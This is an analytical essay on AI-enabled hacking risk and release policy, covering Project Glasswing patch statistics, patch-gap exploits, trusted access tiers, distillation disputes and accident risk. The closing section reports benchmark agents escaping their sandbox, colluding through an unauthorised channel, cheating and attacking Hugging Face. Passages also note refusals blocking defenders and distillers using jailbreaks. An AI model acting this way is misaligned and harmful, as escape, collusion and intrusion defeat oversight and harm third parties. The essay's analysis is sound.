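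Filtering can also fail for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss on biology with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works when developers remove a whole field of knowledge but often fails when they remove only a narrow topic. Removing a whole field makes the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

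Maiwald and colleagues describe one way to reduce that drawback. A developer can train a model so that the dangerous knowledge is stored in a small part of its weights, then produce one version with that part and one without. It could release the weights of the version without the dangerous knowledge and offer the full version only to vetted scientists.

Even a perfect training-data filter protects only the models whose developers use it. Reflection removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data but put off filtering for particular harms until future models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the test about dangerous human pathogens, so an attacker who wants that knowledge doesn't have to retrain a filtered model to get it.

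## What defenders gain from advance notice

Restricting a new closed model can stop attackers from using it, but defenders still have to repair the systems attackers want to target before someone publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. In the earlier formula, d is the share of later harm that this preparation removes.

Getting from a test result to a safer computer takes many steps. Testers find that a closed model has a new ability, the developer announces it, and selected defenders use the model to look for flaws in their software. Someone must then check each flaw, report it to the software's maintainer and write a patch, which the maintainer must ship and users must install. If an open-weight equivalent arrives before users install the patch, attackers can still exploit the flaw, even if the testing was early.

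### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when that ability is widely available. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely, which she argues can't work for long because the cost of reproducing any given ability falls so quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, so a government trying to block it would have to watch more and more people.

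Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay its end, and she supports the existing practice of keeping the newest models private while open-weight equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to start it sooner, by testing for dangerous abilities and forecasting them earlier.

AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Toner also includes defenders without that access. A water company can train its staff and plan how to recover from an attack without using Mythos Preview, provided somebody has told it what to expect. Publishing test results is therefore useful even if the developer then sells the model to everyone.

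A restricted release gives defenders a period when they can use the model and attackers can't. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, both would have had it on the same day. Landolt and colleagues calculate that defenders gain little when both sides get access at the same time.

Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or the necessary repairs might be too hard. She also doesn't apply the idea to loss of control. Societies have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

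### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to give defenders such a head start is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. On April 7, Anthropic announced that 11 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model for defence, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Many of them had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

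In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at building exploits. That gave defenders a little under five months from the announcement, somewhat less than the 168 days Landolt and colleagues calculated as ideal.

The partners found flaws quickly. By May 22, according to Anthropic, about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier.

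CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla could move this fast because it owns the code, employs people who can repair it and ships the updates itself.

In October Anthropic published a much larger figure. Its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based this on a survey of only some of the partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. However, outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already raised this problem with the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writing that almost none of the flaws had patches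 and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

### The queue for patches

In the open-source part of the project, Anthropic scans free software that much of the internet depends on and reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. This part is easier to check because Anthropic publishes running totals.

| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
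| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The May counts of reports and patches come from a copy of Anthropic's page that Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, posted at the time. The September column comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the latest counts come from Anthropic (2026).

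Maintainers patched about 100 of these flaws a month both before and after September, even though the number of reports more than tripled between May and November. Almost 4,500 reports were still waiting for a patch in November. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, although some will turn out not to need a patch.

The slowest step in the process limits how many flaws defenders can deal with before an open-weight equivalent arrives. If that step handles r flaws a month, each flaw takes t months to get through the whole process, and the equivalent arrives after L months, defenders deal with about r(L − t) flaws in that time. With r at 100, L at 4.7 months and t at a guessed 1.5 months, the total is 320 flaws. Another month of lead time would add 100. If writing patches is the slowest step, doubling the number written each month would double the total, but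 using a model that finds flaws twice as fast would not increase it.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in May, when it wrote that checking, reporting and patching had replaced discovery as the bottleneck. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which is about long enough to patch one flaw that somebody had already found and reported.

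Companies that repair their own code wait less for fixes. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them by the same date. Opus 4.7 was on general sale, so this benefit didn't depend on restricted access, although Anthropic says that Glasswing had prompted many organisations to start looking for flaws.

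The usual rules for disclosing flaws also take up much of the lead time. Researchers normally give a maintainer 90 days before making a flaw public, so if Anthropic reported one in early June, the 90 days could still be running when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

The security-data company VulnCheck gives a much lower count of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's November figures of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in two months but only 15 fixes.

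The figure of 217 counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the higher figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of patching, and it rose by 208 over roughly the period in which Garrity counted 15. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

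Garrity also treats a jump in duplicate findings, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that others were finding and fixing the flaws first. But many of the reports duplicated Anthropic's own earlier findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

His complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low severity. The other nine were awaiting a decision. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them that way. False or exaggerated reports take up time that maintainers could have spent on patches, so sending more reports can delay patching,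 which is already the slowest step.

Attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview was not as dangerous as claimed. At the 1.4% rate for all published flaws, attackers would have used about six. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project.

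How much the patches helped depends partly on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a strong model could find, and defenders fix 90. If an attacker's model finds five of the original 100 at random, there is a 42% chance that at least one is still open. If similar models tend to find the same flaws first, the risk is much lower. Someone had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them, which suggests some overlap. Nobody has measured how much the flaws found by Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 overlap.

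Anthropic advises organisations to tighten default settings, require a second form of identification at login and keep thorough logs, because these measures help even when a patch is late. In his Lawfare column, Uren wanted governments to focus on this kind of work instead of restricting models. A government that takes his advice still benefits from advance notice, since tightening security across its agencies takes months too.

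### When attackers can read the fixes

A patch protects the people who install it, but attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was. The danger is greatest in the patch gap, the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Attackers have often needed weeks to exploit a patched flaw. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* gives the example of WannaCry, a 2017 attack that came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit.

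*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's attacks with GLM-5.3 exploited this gap in Firefox. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before it ships the update, and describes them there as ordinary improvements (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and all the public information available up to the release date. They told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet, and left it to work alone.

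It broke into all six releases that were current between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer, which could include saved passwords. Firefox has about 200 million users.

A Russian news summary of the study adds that each attack took GLM-5.3 12 to 48 hours and relied on one further, unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. The published fixes were therefore not enough by themselves. Mozilla closed the extra flaw in Firefox 159 on October 27, after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the result doesn't apply to every browser, though a stronger model might succeed.

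These results mean a patch is less valuable until users have installed it. Suppose Mozilla publishes a fix a week before shipping the update, and every ten days after that, half of the remaining users install it. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, about 20% of users are still exposed when it is ready. If attackers need two days, everyone is exposed, and the update won't ship for another five days. Even if Mozilla shipped the update on the same day as the fix, 87% of users would still be exposed when the two-day exploit was ready. That would fall to 25% if half of the remaining users updated each day. The installation rates are invented, but the example shows how slow updating can waste the time that defenders gained earlier.

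Patching is still better than leaving open a flaw that attackers are likely to find. But if they would never have found it, publishing the fix puts users at risk until they install it. This is a reason to be careful with the thousands of reports still in Anthropic's queue, because GLM-5.3 is already available and each new fix could give attackers a clue. Patches that users installed before late August avoided this problem, at least with respect to GLM-5.3. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and notes that many users may not have installed it.

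Firefox should be close to the best case for advance notice. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, used it to fix hundreds of flaws, and controls its own updates. These fixes didn't make the browser safe, since the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could still break into six consecutive releases in the autumn. The April fixes may have made attacks harder, but this study couldn't detect that because the researchers didn't test GLM-5.3 on a version of Firefox without them.

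### Forecasting from closed-model tests

Defenders without access to a closed model can still prepare if they can predict from its test results what open-weight models will soon be able to do. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI declined to predict that open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

Open-weight models made much of the same jump within months, with Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. A defender who assumed in April that they would catch up within four to seven months would have been about right.

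The closed-model results from April gave defenders four months' notice, much more than tests of open-weight models did. Only weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, anyone who judged the danger from Kimi K3's failure to build a full browser exploit would have thought open-weight models were still far from being able to build one.

Z.ai didn't foresee how good GLM-5.3 would be. The company had trained the model to find flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai hadn't intended it to more than double its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits. A developer's plans are therefore a poor guide to what its next model can do, but a closed model's results at least show what is possible with current methods.

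Anthropic's forecast was too slow. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than three months later. One company's release doesn't fulfil a prediction about many, but attackers need only one such model. Defenders who planned around the early end of Anthropic's range would have expected to have until December.

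Closed-model tests also gave some warning of the Firefox result. Earlier in the year, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model turned eight of them into working exploits. Epoch's study used a different set-up, so the success rates aren't comparable. But anyone who had read Anthropic's study knew that the patch gap was becoming dangerous, and could have worked to shorten it before an open-weight model could exploit it.

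The April jump is only one case, and open-weight developers might take much longer to match the next one. A forecast based on a single closed model still seems good enough to justify preparations that are useful anyway, such as faster updates, which help against ordinary attackers even if the feared model arrives a year late. It seems like weak grounds for measures that do harm if the alarm is false, such as shutting down a useful service.

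Testing a closed model with its safeguards switched off gives defenders more useful advance notice, because criminals may later get the same abilities from open-weight models with few working safeguards. If a developer tested only the version with safeguards, defenders would mostly learn how well the safeguards work.

### Defenders without access

Restraint also shuts out defenders who haven't been approved. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added roughly 150 in June, from more than 15 countries. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so its partners made up at most about 0.1% of that group. It chose them for their reach, and estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, criticises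 this kind of rationed access. Organisations without access still benefit when a partner fixes software they use, but they can't use the model on software they wrote themselves.

Safeguards can also block defenders when they urgently need help. Closed models refused to assist Hugging Face's team after the July break-in, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng's team met similar refusals.

Some reports suggest that excluded defenders were missing less than Anthropic's announcement implied. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle, which was promoting its own product, said its AI system had outperformed Mythos in several tests. If other tools are nearly as good as Mythos at finding flaws, leaving a defender out of Glasswing does less damage, but so does publishing an open-weight model that finds flaws as well as Mythos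 does. Mythos's advantage would then lie mainly in building exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do.

Developers have responded by expanding trusted access. OpenAI, which runs its own programme, made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and permissive in June. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay on the defenders' window in August, a few days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. On August 21, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, the company's code-scanning tool. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund to secure open-source software. If the money pays people to check reports and write patches, it addresses the slowest step.

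In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorised test attacks, and Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, so people no longer need to work for a large company to apply.

The Hacker News reports Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a hacking benchmark. For ordinary customers, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first request. They blocked 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. The access tiers therefore make a difference to people who test systems by attacking them. Defense Access is supposed to block attack tasks, so the results don't show whether a company investigating a break-in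 would still meet refusals.

The timing was a bigger problem. Anthropic opened the tiers on October 6, more than five weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Many security professionals outside Glasswing could therefore download a comparable model without safeguards before they could apply for an Anthropic model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's announcements gave them advance notice, but they had little or no period of exclusive access to the better model.

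Opening access sooner would also have carried risks. If one approved applicant in a thousand were a criminal, 200 partners would probably include none, while 200,000 users would include about 200. This rate is hypothetical, and criminals might apply more often as the programme grew. Until an open-weight equivalent exists, each approved criminal gains an ability he can't get elsewhere. Once an equivalent can be downloaded, approving a criminal by mistake does much less harm, and refusing an honest defender is harder to justify.

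A developer could therefore approve many defenders in advance and widen their access as open-weight models catch up. Advance approval would also help in emergencies, because a team like Hugging Face's can't wait for a company to process its application while an attacker is inside its network. It needs either approval before the break-in or an open-weight model ready on its own machines. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too.

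## How access to closed models helps open-weight developers catch up

Open-weight developers learn a good deal from closed models, partly by using them, so restraint by closed developers might slow them down. Uren's objection leaves this out, because he treats the arrival of open-weight models as something closed developers can't influence. In the earlier formula, a delay would lengthen the lag L, and each extra month of lag prevented about 7 more units of harm.

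### What a release gives away

A company that sells a closed model helps its rivals in several ways. They can train their own models on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation. They can copy methods that the company has published or that its former staff bring with them. They also learn that an ability is achievable, which helps them decide where to focus.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this last kind of help to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

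Withholding a model stops outsiders from training on its answers, except any that leak through approved partners, but it doesn't hide what the model can do. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities when it announced the model, so rivals knew by April that a language model could build serious exploits. A developer could avoid this by keeping the model secret, but then defenders would get no warning either. Publishing methods is a separate decision, since a company can sell a model without explaining how it made it.

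### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at fixing software. It sends thousands of tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, ideally with the teacher's reasoning and a record of the tools the teacher used. The developer then throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce each next word of the teacher's answer.

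AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

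A teacher can also write new tasks or grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek asking Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward when the model attempted a task. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave a student reasoning to imitate.

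Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies reach it through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

### What a student can and can't learn

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. Distillation doesn't require an enormous amount of text either. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

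A small student model can't learn everything its teacher can do, though. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, scored 71.5% on a test of PhD-level science questions. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks, especially those that require recalling many facts.

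Answers copied from a closed model are most useful early in further training, before large-scale reinforcement learning begins. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand argue that the strongest abilities come from the reinforcement learning, which open-weight developers have to do themselves. A final run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts at tasks, and they think having a model like Fable 5 grade every attempt would be extremely expensive and probably too slow.

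Lambert and Brand also say that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. The best public collection of reasoning examples still uses answers from QwQ-32B, a very old model by AI standards. Many researchers have tried to improve on it with answers from stronger models, without clear success, and nobody knows why.

But a distilled model can also outperform the model it was distilled from. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) tested GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that Z.ai had allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 on a set of ten private hacking scenarios built from flaws Lebovic's team had found, including a way to take over accounts at a large American bank. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still did better than GLM-5.1.

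Open-weight developers can catch up in part by training their models on only a closed model's correct solutions. If the closed model solves a problem 30% of the time, a developer who asks eight times has a 94% chance of getting at least one correct solution. The open-weight model therefore learns from better work than the closed model usually produces, and it can then improve further through its own practice.

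Lebovic's test may overstate GLM-5.1's ability, because it used only ten scenarios and the next version, GLM-5.2, did no better than Opus 4.6 in AISI's later tests. The result is still a good counterexample to the idea that a copy must be worse than the original.

### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

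Anthropic says that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during this campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, so MiniMax evidently valued access to the latest closed model.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the same accusation in a White House memorandum of April 23. He alleged that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that he promised to work with American companies against the campaigns. He also wrote that distilled models don't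 match the originals overall, a claim Lebovic disputed.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives later, larger figures from Anthropic's September report. The figures cover different periods, so the last column shows rough daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
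| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of the growth since February may come from better detection, but Anthropic's first round of bans and countermeasures didn't end the practice. On September 8, three American security agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

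China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations in its response to the September advisory, saying that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That is true of distillation in general, and Anthropic agrees that it has legitimate uses, but the company objects to the fake accounts and to rivals using Claude's answers without permission.

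These figures don't measure how much the copying helped. An exchange might contain a valuable worked solution or a request to tidy up some text, and a company might discard most of the exchanges it collects. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to attribute its rivals' success to copying, and the rivals have a reason to deny it.

### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3

The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, which went on sale on July 16. Six days later, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

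China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the accusation lacked evidence and ignored the short time between the American and Chinese releases. The timing does weaken the accusation somewhat. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, only 37 days before Kimi K3 went on sale, and Epoch AI uses three months as a typical length for a training run, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last part of Kimi K3's training. But MiniMax showed that a company can start collecting answers from a new model within a day, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models before June.

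Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance. Ball's view is more credible because OpenAI competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, and would benefit if people dismissed the model as a copy. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, went further and wrote that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

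His essay points to changes in the model's design that, according to Moonshot, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. Moonshot could hardly have learned how to make those changes from Claude's answers. On the podcast, Lambert and Brand added that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by copying those models' answers, and nobody had. This is a good argument, although GLM-5.2 had been out for only about five weeks when they made it.

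Ball and Lambert don't deny that copying helps. In an earlier essay, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert called its benefits "very jagged", with very large gains where a company hasn't yet built its own training process for a skill. He and Brand think copying may save a follower a few months in a particular area. That is small compared with the work Moonshot had to do to build Kimi K3, but it is a large share of a four-to-seven-month lag.

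### Computing power, talent and further training

Epoch AI thinks computing power matters most for catching up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Developers who are behind can partly make up for having less computing power by copying methods, but leaders can copy methods too, particularly from open-weight developers. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers much more than leaders, though Epoch AI doubts that it can close a tenfold gap in computing power.

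A rough calculation turns this into months. Suppose effective computing power (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its use) grows by a factor of g each year for everyone, and a follower has one Gth as much as the leader. If ability depends only on effective computing power, the follower's lag in months is

L = 12 × log G / log g

If g and G are both 10, the lag is 12 months. If distillation makes the follower's computing power go three times as far, G falls to 3.3 and the lag to about 6.3 months. Stopping all distillation would then add 5.7 months, equivalent to about 40 units of harm in the earlier example. The inputs are round numbers, so the closeness of 6.3 months to the measured lag is a coincidence. But the example shows that distillation could greatly shorten the lag even if Lambert is right that Moonshot does most of the work itself.

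Chinese developers also have more computing power for training than their budgets suggest. Lambert and Brand note that these developers serve far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more of their computing power for new models. They believe Chinese companies greatly increased their use of smuggled chips, and of restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia, in the months before Kimi K3. They also describe small, young and unusually focused research teams, and a growing Chinese market in training data. Lambert adds that catching up is cheaper than leading because the follower isn't trying to invent the next approach.

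Further training of an existing model can also produce large gains quickly. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. On another exploit benchmark, with 869 tasks and a six-hour limit, it solved 130 tasks, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. Z.ai made these gains in about two months.

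Claude may still have contributed to these gains, because training on another model's answers is also a form of further training. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude took place in June and July, between the releases of the two models. Those exchanges may have helped with coding, but they are a less likely source of the exploit skills because Anthropic's safeguards block most advanced hacking requests.

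AsiaOne quotes an anonymous US official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. It also quotes two anonymous people familiar with Chinese developers, who call distillation one factor among several. The published evidence fits the second view better, but it is too limited to show how much each factor contributed.

### Whether restraint has delayed anyone

Closed developers can make a model harder to copy while still selling it. Anthropic still sells Claude but has added classifiers that look for distillation, and has restricted customers from moving a stronger model's reasoning into a weaker model with fewer safeguards. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's early results from October showed that distillers could collect 90% to 99% less data, and that the new classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. This burdens customers much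 less than safeguards against hacking do, although some had to change their software.

Even a 99% cut in the tokens a company collects may leave enough to be useful. If MiniMax had collected 100 billion tokens, it would still have between 1 billion and 10 billion, and distilling R1 took about 4 billion. The cut would hurt most when a company needs examples of many different skills.

The best evidence of a delay is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. An anonymous source said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it was late, and that new American limits on overseas computing could push it into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas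 computing power entirely.

But even if one model is late, open-weight models may not gain new abilities any later. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that same week and says a new design lets it match much larger models. The computing limits, which took effect on November 19, will also make it harder to tell what effect the safeguards have, because any slowdown from now on could come from the limits or the safeguards.

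Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general sale, is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether withholding a model slows open-weight developers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came close to its exploit scores within five months. That is an ordinary lag for open-weight models, which suggests that withholding Mythos Preview did little to slow their developers.

One case can't establish this, mainly because nobody knows how long Z.ai would have taken if Mythos Preview had gone on sale in April. Withholding the model delayed Z.ai by about three months if it would otherwise have taken two, but not at all if it would have taken five anyway. The announcement may even have sped Z.ai up by showing that the goal was reachable.

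Z.ai could also learn from GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, which were sold with safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, while all the other misuse it describes involved weaker Claude models. So the experiment tested the effect of one company withholding one model while similar ones stayed available. If every leading developer had withheld its best model, the developers behind them might have taken longer to catch up.

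Comparing a model's hacking ability with its other skills could help isolate the effect of blocking hacking answers. If blocking them slows imitators, open-weight models should lag further in hacking than in other skills. The Decoder used this reasoning to explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at exploits. But in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by less in hacking than overall. This may not be a fair test, because the models GLM-5.2 could have learned from had weaker safeguards than Fable 5.

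Withholding a stronger model's answers may also do unusually little to slow other developers in catching up at writing exploits. A program can check whether an exploit works, so they can train a model by trial and error without those answers. Advice on growing a virus in a laboratory can't be checked automatically, so developers would probably depend more on a stronger model's answers to learn it. Withholding those answers could therefore delay them for longer than it did in hacking.

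## Dangers from a developer's own models

If a rival has published an equally capable model, criminals who can't use a developer's model can switch to the rival's, but the developer's model is still just as likely to cause an accident.

### Risks that add up

Suppose two developers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of at least one accident in a given year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or 3.96%. If testing halves one developer's risk, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%.

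Testing therefore removes 0.98 percentage points of risk. It would remove 1 point if the second developer didn't exist, so the second developer reduces the benefit by only a fiftieth. In the earlier formula for misuse, an equivalent open-weight model that is already available eliminates the benefit of testing.

The two accidents probably aren't independent, since developers train their models in similar ways and can end up with similar faults. At the extreme, if the accidents always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 2%. Halving one developer's risk would then leave that chance unchanged, although it would mean fewer accidents. But similar faults also make one developer's discoveries useful to the other. If the first developer halves its own risk and its findings cut the second's by a quarter, the chance of at least one accident falls to 2.49%, assuming the accidents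 are independent.

When a developer withholds a model, some accidents may happen anyway, because customers who wanted it for unsupervised work may use a rival's model, which could also misbehave. This doesn't apply to accidents inside the developer's own laboratory, where a model can do damage even if the developer never sells it. Withholding the model from customers won't prevent those accidents, but testing, monitoring and isolating it might.

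### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to build working exploits. It had reduced the models' safeguards, as testers often do, and meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The agents escaped the test environment, shared discoveries through an unauthorised channel, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

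The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, and a more capable research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped each other cheat and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

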